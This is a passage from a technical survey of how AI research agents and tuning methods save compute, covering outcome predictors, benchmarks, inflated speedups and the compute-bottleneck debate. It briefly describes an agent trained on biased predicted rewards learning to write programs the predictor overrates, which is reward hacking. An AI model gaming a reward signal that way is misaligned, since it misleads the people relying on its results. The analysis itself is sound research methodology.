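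For an agent, it matters more whether the predictions find the best candidates. Wang and colleagues drew pools of 16 candidates and let each method choose three. Adding records from the same environment cut regret by an average of 58%, and adding records from other environments cut it by 52%. But the language model achieved most of the improvement over random choice without records. In the five pretraining environments, average regret was 0.0111 bits per byte for a random choice, 0.0025 for the language model alone and 0.0012 with records from other environments. The standard deviation between seeds of the reference models was 0.003 to 0.006, so the 0.0013 improvement from adding records is smaller than the noise in one run.

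They also simulated a longer search on a model with 100 million weights. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived and the method chose three. After 24 choices, the best gain was 15.8% higher with 244 records from the same environment than without records, and 11.6% higher with 244 records from other environments. The candidates came from a pool that the team had already run, so these figures measure how well the method chooses among given ideas. They average only five simulated searches.

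On the same 100-million-weight model, records mattered more than the choice of language model or the amount of reasoning. Across 13 language models, rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Without records, Claude Opus 5's correlation rose from 0.61 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.65 at the highest. With records, it was 0.89 at the lowest effort. This case was favourable because all 320 records came from the target environment. With records from other environments, the average improvement was 0.10, and in two of the five environments the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

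The reasoning traces collected by Foster and colleagues are consistent with this. Choices whose traces cited at least five scores from earlier programs were right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for those that cited none. Choices that relied on arguments about architecture were slightly less accurate than the rest. Pairs with more relevant history may be easier to judge, so the comparison doesn't prove that citing scores helps.

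### Judging programs and ideas

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two programs had scored better on the test data. It used 18,438 pairs drawn from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning competitions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always picked the more complex program. Accuracy was only about 57% without a written analysis of the data set, when the models had just the task description and code.

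Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identified the better one in only 72.2% of pairs, because validation and test results often disagreed. Predicting from the code therefore gives about half the improvement over guessing that running the programs does. Prediction was harder for longer lists, ranking the best program first in 31% of lists of five, compared with 20% by chance, and the rank correlation was about 0.23.

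Zheng and colleagues used these predictions in an agent that writes ten drafts and runs one. The agent reached its best performance in a sixth of the usual time, but the test covered only five tasks with three runs each. The 1.6-fold speed-up that Foster and colleagues measured is based on much more data.

A model trained for this choice makes it more accurately than a general one. Lee, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights on 5,000 of the same pairs, which took about 34 GPU-hours and raised its accuracy on 12,438 other pairs from 54.5% to 79.4%. On the 38% of pairs where it was most confident, it was right 95% of the time. Two agents then used the model during their search instead of running experiments, and Zheng and colleagues' agent used it instead of a language-model judge. The time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, while average scores stayed within 0.01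 of the original or rose.

They prove that a prediction computed from the task and the code can't lead to better choices than the best possible judge would make from the same information, however long the predictor reasons. Only running something adds evidence, which fits the large effect of pilot experiments on accuracy in the tests by Foster and colleagues. Weak predictions can do harm if the search treats them as measurements. A selector that was right on 56% of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents, because its errors remained in the search until something ran.

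The same danger arises when researchers train an agent on predicted results instead of real ones. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses predicted outcomes as the reward for reinforcement learning and treats their error as a bias plus random noise. The noise averages out over many examples, but a consistent bias would teach the agent to write the kind of program whose results the predictor overestimates. Wang and colleagues note that this method uses some real runs to correct the bias.

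Language models can also forecast results from a description of an idea, without code. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models which one won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time, which is near chance. After fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs, and with a search tool for older papers, it reached 77% on 1,585 new pairs. Fine-tuning it to write out its reasoning before answering gave no improvement, probably because the reasoning it learned from was poor.

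On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five expert researchers was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of seven pairs. Using the best expert on each topic raised human accuracy to 60%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models. The paper cautions that its leaderboard data may be noisy, and it does not test whether the forecasts help anyone choose ideas.

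### The cost of the records

Predicting results takes little compute, but producing the experiment records that the predictions rely on can take a great deal. Scoring 16 candidates with Claude Opus 5 costs about $6.30, which Wang and colleagues compare with roughly $127 for a typical 42-GPU-hour experiment. At that rate, scoring 1,000 drafts would cost about as much as three such experiments.

The reported gains in the simulated search don't account for the compute used to produce the records. At the average of 18 GPU-hours per run in that environment, the 24 chosen runs took about 430 GPU-hours and the 244 records about 4,400. The records from other environments averaged 68 GPU-hours each, or about 16,500 in total. Gathering them for one search would not be worth a 12 to 16% improvement in the best gain. The method makes sense for a team that already has records from earlier work or can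 reuse them across many searches.

### Leakage

The result of a published experiment may be in a language model's training data, in which case the test measures memory rather than prediction. Wen and colleagues guard against this by including in each test pair at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off and by searching only older papers. On a stricter test of 33 pairs from unpublished projects, accuracy fell to 63.6% (21 correct). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve.

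Leakage can also come from how researchers split their data. In the corpus that Lee, Yang and colleagues used, each of the 895 programs appears about 11 times on average in 5,000 training pairs. A model can learn which programs are strong and recognise them in new pairs. On pairs where the model had seen neither program, its accuracy was 71.5% instead of 79.4%. By the formula, that lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.62. All 26 tasks also appeared in training, so even the lower figure does not measure how well the model would do on a new task.

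### Small runs and new kinds of idea

A predictor trained on small runs predicts small-scale gains, so its accuracy at full scale also depends on how well those gains correlate with full-scale gains. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.77 with small-scale gains, and those have a correlation of 0.8 with full-scale gains. If the two errors are independent, the predictions have a correlation of about 0.62 with full-scale gains. More small-scale records can improve only the first correlation. The largest model in Wang and colleagues' study had about 7 billion weights, and all their evidence for transfer between environments comes from pretraining models with under 200 million weights.

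Unfamiliar ideas are harder to predict because few past results resemble them, which is also what makes them interesting. A single correlation for a whole pool can hide this difference. Suppose an agent has 90 drafts of familiar tuning changes, with $\sigma = 0.005$ and $\rho = 0.8$, and 10 unfamiliar ideas, with $\sigma = 0.020$ and $\rho = 0.2$, and that both groups have the same average gain. The familiar draft with the highest predicted gain has an expected gain of 0.010, compared with 0.006 for its unfamiliar counterpart, so an agent with one run should choose the familiar draft. But the best gain from running all ten unfamiliar ideas would be about 0.031, compared with only 0.012 from running all 90 familiar drafts.

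An agent that always runs its top-ranked draft would never make this discovery and would gather no records that could improve its predictions for such ideas. Reserving some runs for drafts with low or uncertain predicted ranks would address both problems. It would also let the team estimate $\rho$ without the bias that comes from using only top-ranked drafts.

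## How savings are measured and how large they are

In the tests by Foster and colleagues, reasoning about drafts made the agent's search 1.6 times as fast, which is a saving in compute for the same result. The same searches can also be described as raising the final score by 4% on the same budget, so a paper can lead with whichever figure looks better.

### One pair of curves, two savings

Suppose random search and a cleverer method tune the same recipe, at 64 GPU-hours per run. The table gives the best loss that each has found so far:

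| Runs | GPU-hours | Random search | Cleverer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 2.540 | 2.520 |
| 8 | 512 | 2.525 | 2.508 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2.516 | 2.506 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 2.511 | 2.505 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 2.508 | 2.504 |

The cleverer method reaches 2.508 after 8 runs and random search after 64, an 8-fold speedup. If both use 64 runs, the cleverer method reaches 2.504 instead of 2.508. That 0.16% improvement is half the seed noise in the 300-million-weight model mentioned earlier.

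The speedup also depends on the target loss. It is about 3-fold for 2.520 and 8-fold for 2.508, but it can't be calculated for 2.504 because random search never reaches that loss.

The small reduction in loss can still be worth more compute than the speedup saves. With the exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, lowering the loss by 0.16% is equivalent to using about 3% more training compute. For a final run the size of Hugging Face's, that is roughly 9,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what random search used in the table. This holds only if the reduction is real and persists at that scale.

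*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares LLMTuna, a tuner based on a language model, with Optuna's TPE. LLMTuna reached its best result, 0.9780 bits per byte, on its tenth trial. TPE reached its best, 0.9808, on trial 22 of 30. LLMTuna therefore needed less than half as many trials to reach a result 0.3% better. Each method ran only one search, so luck could explain the difference in quality. If the comparison kept Optuna's default of ten random trials at the start, LLMTuna found its best result before TPE began using earlier results to choose new trials.

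### The Black-Box Optimization Challenge

The best-known large speedup over random search comes from a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) say in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* that they organised it to show decisively that Bayesian optimization is better than random search. A survey had found that at most 7% of papers at two leading conferences used anything beyond manual tuning, grid search and random search.

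Sixty-five teams submitted programs, which then tuned hyperparameters on 60 hidden problems without human help. Each problem combined a standard model, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, with a data set and an error measure. A program got 16 rounds of eight guesses and didn't see the names of the hyperparameters. A score of 0 is as good as a single random guess, and 100 is the best known result.

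| Method | Score | Random guesses needed for the same score | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (Huawei) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO, default settings | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Scikit-Optimize (Gaussian process) | 88.1 | 2,114 | 16.5 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| pycma (CMA-ES) | 78.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

The winner cut the remaining gap to 100 from 24.2 points to 6.5, a factor of 3.7, which translates into a 121-fold speedup. Scikit-Optimize halved the gap and counts as 16.5 times faster. The speedups are much larger than the reductions in the gap because random search's gap shrank with roughly the fourth root of the number of guesses, so halving it took about 16 times as many guesses.

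The evidence that surrogates help is still strong. All of the top 20 teams used one, and 61 of the 65 teams beat random search. The random baseline was fair because it drew hyperparameters on the same transformed scales the teams used, such as a logarithmic scale for learning rate.

Much of the gap between TuRBO, a free package, and the winner came from TuRBO sometimes failing badly. It usually did very well, and with medians instead of means, it scored 98.9 and the winner 99.2. The second-placed team, from NVIDIA, took half its guesses from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, and scored 92.9.

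But the contest's problems were small enough to run on ordinary processors, and most research teams can't run 128 trials at 64 GPU-hours each. The contest also didn't allow early stopping. Contestants had three months of feedback on 60 similar problems, which many used to tune their own programs, and the 121-fold figure doesn't include that work.

### Looking results up instead of training

A fair comparison of search methods requires many repeated searches on many tasks, which takes too much compute if each trial is a real training run. Researchers therefore replace the training runs with tabular or surrogate benchmarks. A tabular benchmark stores the results of completed training runs, and a search method looks up each candidate's result in the table. A surrogate benchmark fits a regression model to stored results, so it can also estimate results for settings that nobody has trained.

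LCBench is a table of learning curves for small neural networks. It covers 35 classification data sets and seven hyperparameters, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization via Budget Allocation in Lipschitz Spaces* (2025). *FIRE* (2026) describes 2,000 curves of 51 epochs for each of the data sets it uses. YAHPO Gym provides surrogate models for LCBench and many other problems. HPOBench includes several kinds of task, and JAHS-Bench-201 lets a method choose the network's architecture along with its hyperparameters.

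The newer collections are larger or closer to current practice. For *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on 3,095 tasks with 30 seeds each. These 557,100 searches of 100 trials took about 50,600 CPU-hours and used no GPUs. At 64 GPU-hours per trial, they would have taken about 3.6 billion GPU-hours. *BBOmix* (2026) covers 35 tasks in which networks learn representations of biological data.

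*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) presents what is probably the first of these benchmarks to cover the tuning of fairly large language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a late training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The benchmark contains recorded runs for five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and for three others. The runs took 8,454 H100 GPU-hours for training and 3,395 for evaluation.

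Benchmarks that look results up instead of running experiments leave out several difficulties of real research. Huai and colleagues point out that they omit a project's logs, configuration files and procedures, so a method that can read error messages gains no advantage from doing so. A surrogate also returns a score for every setting, even one that would run out of memory in a real run. In the autoresearch comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, more than half of random search's trials ran out of memory.

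Stored results also hide the randomness of training. If a table holds one seed per setting, a setting with a lucky run counts as better than it is, and looking it up again returns the same number. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting once, so their 25 repeats of each search measure the variation from the search but not from training.

Surrogates add errors of their own. Klein and colleagues warn that surrogates may give inaccurate scores to settings far from those in their training data. Some surrogates also accept settings that can't exist. Those in the HPO-B collection, for example, treat a choice between options as continuous numbers, so a search method can select a blend of two options.

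### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*carps* (Benjamins, Graf and colleagues, 2025) provides one interface to 3,336 tasks and 28 variants of nine families of search methods. The paper compares one method per family on small representative subsets of the tasks, with 20 seeds. For every type of task, many of the methods did not differ significantly, partly because the test is strict. With nine methods and 20 tasks, two methods count as significantly different only if their average ranks are at least about 2.7 places apart. The ranking also changed during the searches and mostly settled only after 60 to 80% of the budget had been used.

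Two 2026 studies found different results for early stopping. On BBOmix, random search fell behind as the budget grew, and TPE gave small, inconsistent gains over it. CQR, a surrogate method based on quantile regression, did much better, but every method that stopped weak runs early beat CQR in the same simulated time. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026) compared eight methods for tuning a program that follows moving people through video. The two that used Hyperband to drop weak settings after a few scenes needed less compute than those that ran every scene, but scored lowest. A few epochs of training apparently predicted the final result better than a few scenes did.

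On the DPO benchmark, Mahadik and colleagues gave each method two machines for the time eight full runs take, enough for about 16 full runs in total. The table shows the improvement over random search, averaged over the five models and measured in standard deviations of the scores across settings. Each row uses a different surrogate built from the same recorded runs.

| Surrogate | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
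|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Three nearest neighbors | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Five nearest neighbors | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

CQR was the only method clearly better than random search on all four, but BOHB did best on the first. A benchmark with only a Gaussian-process surrogate would have had a different winner. With a budget of about two full runs, no method was detectably different from random search, because the budget usually ran out before any method could use its results.

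The choice of which metric to optimize mattered more than any of these differences. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss, its average regret on four chat benchmarks was 0.62, where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst. Reaching a low validation loss in half the time would therefore help little in finding settings that do well on these benchmarks.

### What a tuning budget does to a ranking

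AlgoPerf is a contest between training algorithms (an optimizer together with its schedule and settings) that shows how strongly a comparison depends on the tuning each algorithm gets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) set out the rules. Each algorithm has to train several networks to fixed validation targets on fixed hardware as fast as possible. Under the external-tuning rules, it gets a few trials per task, with settings drawn from its own search space, and only the fastest trial counts. Under the self-tuning rules, any time spent tuning counts toward the measured training time.

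*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest, which had 18 entries and eight tasks. Under the external-tuning rules, which allowed five trials per task, a version of Shampoo won and trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned variant of Adam. Schedule-Free AdamW won among entries without external tuning and was about 8% faster than that group's baseline. It would have come eighth under the external-tuning rules.

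Shampoo was about 24% faster than this self-tuning winner on the seven tasks that both could train. But Shampoo's time came from five trials run in parallel. If all five ran until they reached the target, they used at least 3.8 times as much compute as the self-tuning winner's single run. Shampoo's faster training would make up for the extra compute only if the team reused the winning settings many times.

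*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round that used only the self-tuning rules, on nine tasks. Separately, the researchers tried 100 settings of four algorithms on every task. The score is the time budget divided by the time taken to reach the target, so a score of 2 means reaching it in half the budget.

| Algorithm | Best single setting for all nine tasks | Best setting for each task | Settings that mostly failed |
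|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon is clearly the fastest if a team can tune it separately for each task. With the same settings for every task, it loses more than half its speed and falls slightly behind NAdamW, a variant of Adam. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the best expected score because almost any setting works. A researcher could therefore make any of the three rank first by choosing the tuning budget.

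These scores are partly estimates, because Kasimbeg and colleagues used a power law to extend the curve of any run that did not reach the target in time. The result of the best of 100 single runs also depends partly on luck. In the contest itself, the leading Muon entry rose from sixth place to first when the team made the targets 12% easier.

### How speedups become inflated

Comparing against **a weak baseline** is the easiest way to get a large speedup. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) gave language-model and classical tuners equal budgets on tabular data and traced the language model's head start to a good default configuration. It recommends starting the classical search from that default. In the second AlgoPerf round, the runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, but its warmup was 500,000 steps, over four times the length of the longest task, so it behaved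 like plain AdamW. In effect, a well-tuned standard method came second of 13, while an entry that actually used AdEMAMix came twelfth. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) asks optimizer papers to report the number of trials per optimizer and whether every baseline had the same tuning budget.

Random search with twice the budget is a useful extra baseline, and it did well on the 117 small data sets in the Hyperband paper. In the 2020 challenge, pycma had a speedup of 1.7 over random search, so it beat random search at equal budgets but would have lost to random search with twice the budget.

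Whether a search method shows a speedup can depend on the range a team searches. Suppose good learning rates span a factor of two. In a range from 0.00001 to 0.1, about 7.5% of random draws on a logarithmic scale are good, and random search needs 39 draws for a 95% chance of hitting one. In a range that spans only a factor of four, half the draws are good and five are enough. A method that needs five trials in either range is about 8 times faster than random search in the wide range and no faster in the narrow one. A comparison on the narrow range also leaves out the compute that someone used earlier to find where good learning rates lie.

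**Too few seeds** can make a lucky run look like a saving. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that looks for better ways to train a small language model in 20 minutes. Its best result was 0.964 bits per byte, against 1.020 for a simple loop that keeps any change that helps. Five repeats of the experiment phase from identical inputs gave results from 0.964 to 1.020, averaging 0.994. The average gain was therefore 0.026, less than half the best run's 0.056.

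Many reported savings also leave out the tuner's own compute. In the DPO project, evaluation added 40% to the training compute, but the budgets for the simulated searches excluded it. Excluding it favors methods that stop runs early, because they evaluate candidates at several checkpoints. Choosing the tuner's own settings can take even more compute. In the video-tracking study, running every search method on every combination of tracker and data set would have taken 64 searches of two to seven hours each. Trying 16 settings of each method would have raised that to more than 1,000 searches.

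A search can take less wall-clock time without using less compute. Sixteen machines finish 64 runs of 64 hours each in 256 hours instead of the 4,096 hours one machine would take, but this 16-fold speedup saves no GPU-hours. A method that keeps machines busy, as ASHA does, can reduce both wall-clock time and GPU-hours, but readers can tell only if a paper reports the two separately.

### The savings side by side

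The table lists a headline figure for each group of methods.

| Method | Headline saving | Baseline | Scale | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from earlier results (Turner and colleagues) | 121-fold fewer trials | Random search | Standard models on ordinary processors | 2021 |
| Stopping weak runs (Lisha Li and colleagues) | 6- to 70-fold | Random search | Small networks and kernel classifiers | 2018 |
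| Forecasting learning curves (Adriaensen and colleagues) | 2- to 6-fold on 45 of 53 tasks | Training every run to the end | Mostly small networks, recorded runs | 2023 |
| Tuning on a small model (*Tensor Programs V*) | Search used 7% of the final run's compute | None for the search itself | 6.7 billion weights | 2022 |
| Extrapolating across model sizes (Wang and Kanamori) | 2.9-fold, estimated | Running all seven options at full scale | 520 million weights | 2026 |
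| Growing a checkpoint (Mallik and colleagues) | None by the end of training, if the checkpoint's compute counts | Training from scratch | 287 million weights | 2026 |
| Language-model agent with CMA-ES (Ferreira and colleagues) | 0.3% lower loss, no speedup given | TPE with the same 24 GPU-hours | Five-minute runs | 2026 |
| Predicting which draft is better (Foster and colleagues) | 1.6-fold | Same agent, drafts chosen at random | One GPU for a day | 2026 |
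| Choosing experiments in general (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 2.3-fold (1.15 to 4.37) | Human experts | 40 GPU-hours per problem | 2026 |

Only the first three rows are roughly comparable, because all three baselines train every candidate to the end on small models. Even so, the first row counts trials, the second counts training time, and the 70-fold figure comes from one unusual classifier. The last two rows both concern agents doing research, but one compares them with human experts and the other with a random choice among the agent's own drafts. The 7% in the fourth row is not a speedup, because nobody ran the same search at full size.

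Studies that gave both approaches the same tasks and budget are the most reliable guide to whether choosing candidates well or stopping them early works better. In BBOmix, stopping early did better. On the DPO benchmark, the better approach depends on the surrogate, and ASHA and CQR were never more than 0.14 standard deviations apart.

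## Whether the savings are bounded or compound

Each saving in the last table is for one method measured against one baseline. A research team also needs to know whether it can combine the savings, and whether saving compute now helps it save more later. In the running example, the combined saving is limited because the team must still train the winner at full scale, which takes 64 GPU-hours. Training all 64 candidates at full scale would take 4,096 GPU-hours, so the saving can't exceed 64-fold. If only half of the chosen winners hold up at full scale, each finding needs two confirmation runs on average, and the limit drops to 32-fold.

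Successive halving already cuts compute 16-fold, to 256 GPU-hours. Training the winner takes 64 of those hours, and the losing candidates use the other 192. Any method added to halving can at best eliminate those 192, a further 4-fold saving.

### Savings that overlap

Suppose a language model ranks the 64 candidates and the team runs only the top 16. On its own, this saves 4-fold. If that multiplied with the 16-fold saving from halving, the whole search would take 64 GPU-hours, which would leave no compute for the losing candidates.

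The total depends on which 48 candidates the language model discards. Suppose they are the ones that halving would have cut first, 32 of them after 1 GPU-hour each and 16 after 2 each. Skipping them saves 64 GPU-hours, so the search takes 192 instead of 256. The combined saving is 21-fold, of which the ranking contributes a factor of only 1.3. It adds little because both methods save mostly on obviously weak candidates, which a team can remove only once.

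Each of the six cuts in halving discards runs that have used 32 GPU-hours in total, from 32 runs of 1 GPU-hour at the first cut to a single run of 32 GPU-hours at the last. Predicting that the runner-up will lose therefore saves as much compute as identifying the 32 weakest candidates, but the runner-up is the hardest loser to predict.

Savings come closer to multiplying when they have different sources. Training code that runs twice as fast halves the compute time of every run, including the confirmation run, whatever the search method.

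### How much of the compute goes to search

A project also uses compute for things other than search. If search takes a share $f$ of the compute and a method makes it $s$ times more efficient, the overall saving is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. With $f = 0.8$ and $s = 16$, the project as a whole saves 4-fold. Even if search took no compute at all, the saving would be 5-fold. Further improvements also matter less and less. At the start, cutting search compute by 1% saves 0.8% of the total. After the 16-fold improvement, search is only a fifth of what remains, and the same cut saves 0.2%.

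Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. About $5 billion went to research and development, of which roughly a tenth paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The table adds Hugging Face's 3-billion-weight model and treats everything except the final runs as search:

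| Project | Share of final runs | Overall saving if search is 2.3 times as efficient | If 16 times | If search is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 2.0 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 2.0 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Hugging Face | 63% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The factor of 2.3 is the multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for the best language model against human experts.

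The last column overstates the possible savings, because compute outside the final runs also goes to synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. If search was only half of OpenAI's compute outside the final runs, $f$ is 0.45 and eliminating search compute would cut the total by a factor of just 1.8. The estimate of total spending is also uncertain. News reports gave research compute as $1 billion, spread over several years for accounting, and Epoch AI assumed two years. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the limit for OpenAI 12.5 instead of 10.4. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

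Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not calculations performed, and the two differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Spending is the better measure when the limit is in GPU-hours. But some of the spending on experiments pays for idle time, which choosing better candidates doesn't recover.

The share $f$ also changes over time. Epoch AI considers it likely that OpenAI used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, so $f$ probably rose. Agents that write and judge code also use compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Better selection does little to reduce the compute that agents use, and an agent that drafts 15 programs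 for each one it runs increases it.

The formula assumes that the team does the same research with less compute, but most teams would use the saving to search more. A search that is 16 times as efficient can cover 1,024 candidates instead of 64 with the same compute. Under the normal model used earlier, this raises the expected best candidate from 2.34 to 3.25 standard deviations above the average, a 39% larger gain.

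### The same drafts and better drafts

In tests by Foster and colleagues, the best preference model closed about 70% of the gap between random choice and an oracle that ran every draft and scored 0.748. An oracle that chose by the hidden test scores reached 0.759. Better choices among the same drafts can therefore add only 0.02 to 0.03 to the score, while the best published results, which score 1, are about 0.24 above either oracle.

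The oracles set an upper limit only for a greedy agent, which always takes the draft with the best current score. An agent that chose a weaker draft because it would be easier to improve might do better. Foster and colleagues also tested their models on one other decision, which finished program to submit, and found no significant gain. They haven't yet tested them on choosing which earlier program to modify.

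The limit rises if the agent writes more drafts. In tests on recorded searches, both the oracle's advantage over the average draft and the preference model's advantage grew with the number of drafts. But under the normal model, going from 15 drafts to 150 raises a perfect judge's gain by only about half, and going from 150 to 1,500 raises it by about a quarter.

Better drafts don't have this problem. If a stronger language model raises the average draft by one standard deviation, choosing among 15 of its drafts works as well as choosing among about 200 of the old model's. This is the strongest part of the argument that savings compound, but it depends on language models continuing to improve, and better experiment selection contributes only a small part of that improvement.

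### Whether records keep paying

Past experiments improve later predictions, so a team that runs experiments also improves its selector. In the study of research world models by Wang and colleagues, the number of past records given to the language model varied between environments. The table orders the environments by that number. The GPU-hours are the number of records times the average compute per run in each environment.

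| Environment | Records supplied | GPU-hours behind them | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 13,800 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Distillation for mathematics | 180 | 6,700 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining, 100 million weights | 320 | 5,700 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Speed of a finished model | 457 | 7,300 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Pretraining a diffusion model | 536 | 38,600 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

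The improvement is 0.14 with 34 records and 0.27 with 180, but only 0.32 with 536. The five environments differ in many other ways, so these figures don't form a single learning curve. If they did, each of the first 34 records would have added about 30 times as much as each record after the 180th. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of records within an environment, which would show whether each added record helps less. Returns have to diminish eventually in any case, because at a correlation of 0.90, perfect predictions would raise the expected gain per choice by at most 11%.

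Records may also lose value as the recipe improves, because each time a team adopts a winning change, its old results describe changes to a recipe it no longer uses. Wang and colleagues kept the reference recipe fixed in each environment, so they didn't test this. Their results with records from other environments give a rough idea of the loss. For the model with 100 million weights, records from the same environment raised the correlation by 0.28 and records from other environments raised it by 0.14, though on different test sets. For one target, the Marin model, records from other environments made the choice of candidates slightly worse.

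Gathering records saves compute overall only if a team uses them often enough. If the best gain grows with the number of runs as it does for random draws, the simulated search would have needed about 51 runs without records to match its 24 runs with them, or about 480 more GPU-hours. Gathering the records took 4,400 GPU-hours, so a team that gathered them only for this purpose would need about nine such searches to recover that compute. This estimate is rough, and successive searches on the same recipe would probably find less each time.

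A team also gains records without using extra compute whenever it runs an experiment for another reason. Even the simulated search that started with no records had 21 results to learn from by its last round.

### Reinvesting the savings

The compounding argument also depends on extra compute producing better results, since a team would spend its savings on more compute. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents $500 per run to improve an open language model. The money covered training, model calls and evaluation. The agents could change the model's training data, its training settings and its harness, the program that runs the model on a task. Two agents also repeated their runs on two benchmarks with $1,000 per run, for four repeated runs in total.

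Three of the four scores rose, but two rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is seven more successes in 300 attempts and five more in 267. On a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 spent $869, up from $440, and scored 0.06 lower. Each score comes from one run, so noise could explain any of these differences.

No run used its whole allowance, because the agents stopped when they judged the work finished. Of the six agents, Claude Opus 5.5 spent the most, $2,084 over five benchmarks, and came second, while an agent that spent $1,096 came third. For agents like these, a method that frees compute saves money but may not lead to more findings.

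In one case, Qwen3.8-27B was both researcher and subject. It compared its candidates on six tasks, where the best one scored 0.75 and the original scored 0.58. On the full set of 37 tasks, the submitted system scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. The apparent gain came from choosing the best candidate on too few tasks, and a system that carried such gains into its next round would have no real improvement to build on. Meng and colleagues note that they measured improvement within single runs, and that nobody has yet checked whether their improved systems do better research.

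### More expensive full-scale runs

Avoiding a full-scale run saves more compute as runs grow. If runs grow from 64 to 640 GPU-hours, ranking a pool of drafts with a language model still takes the same amount of compute, so the ranking takes a tenth as much compute relative to a run as it did before.

With restarts, halving's largest possible speedup over random search could also rise, from 9.1 to 64, if the first rung stays at 1 GPU-hour. But that rung would then be 0.16% of a full run instead of 1.6%, and small runs already predict the effects of some kinds of change unreliably. If the first rung stays at 1.6% of a full run, the limit remains 9.1.

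Larger final runs can even lower the limit for the project as a whole. The project with $f = 0.8$ uses 80 units of compute on search and 20 on its final run. If the final run grows to 200 units and search stays at 80, $f$ falls to 0.29, and eliminating search compute would reduce the project's total only 1.4-fold. The limit stays the same only if search grows in proportion to the final run.

### The argument about compute bottlenecks

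Most of the published debate is about the larger question of whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more hardware. Experiment selection comes up as a possible way around the compute shortage.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptical case before responding to it. On this view, researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and they can only improve their use of compute up to a point. Once they have fully optimised their experiments, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find. Better experiment selection would then be a one-time gain for the field.

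Economists express the same idea with a production function, where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is the amount of thinking (by people or AI), and $Y$ is the speed of progress:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{q} + (1-\alpha) L^{q}\right]^{1/q}$$

The exponent $q$ measures how well thinking can replace compute. With $K = 1$ and $q = -1$, the formula becomes $1/(\alpha + (1-\alpha)/L)$, which is Amdahl's law again with $f = 1-\alpha$ and $s = L$. For negative $q$ there is a maximum speed, however much thinking is added, but at $q = 0$ there is none. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the maximum is 2 times the current speed for $q = -1$, about 6 times for $q = -0.4$ and 32 times for $q = -0.2$.

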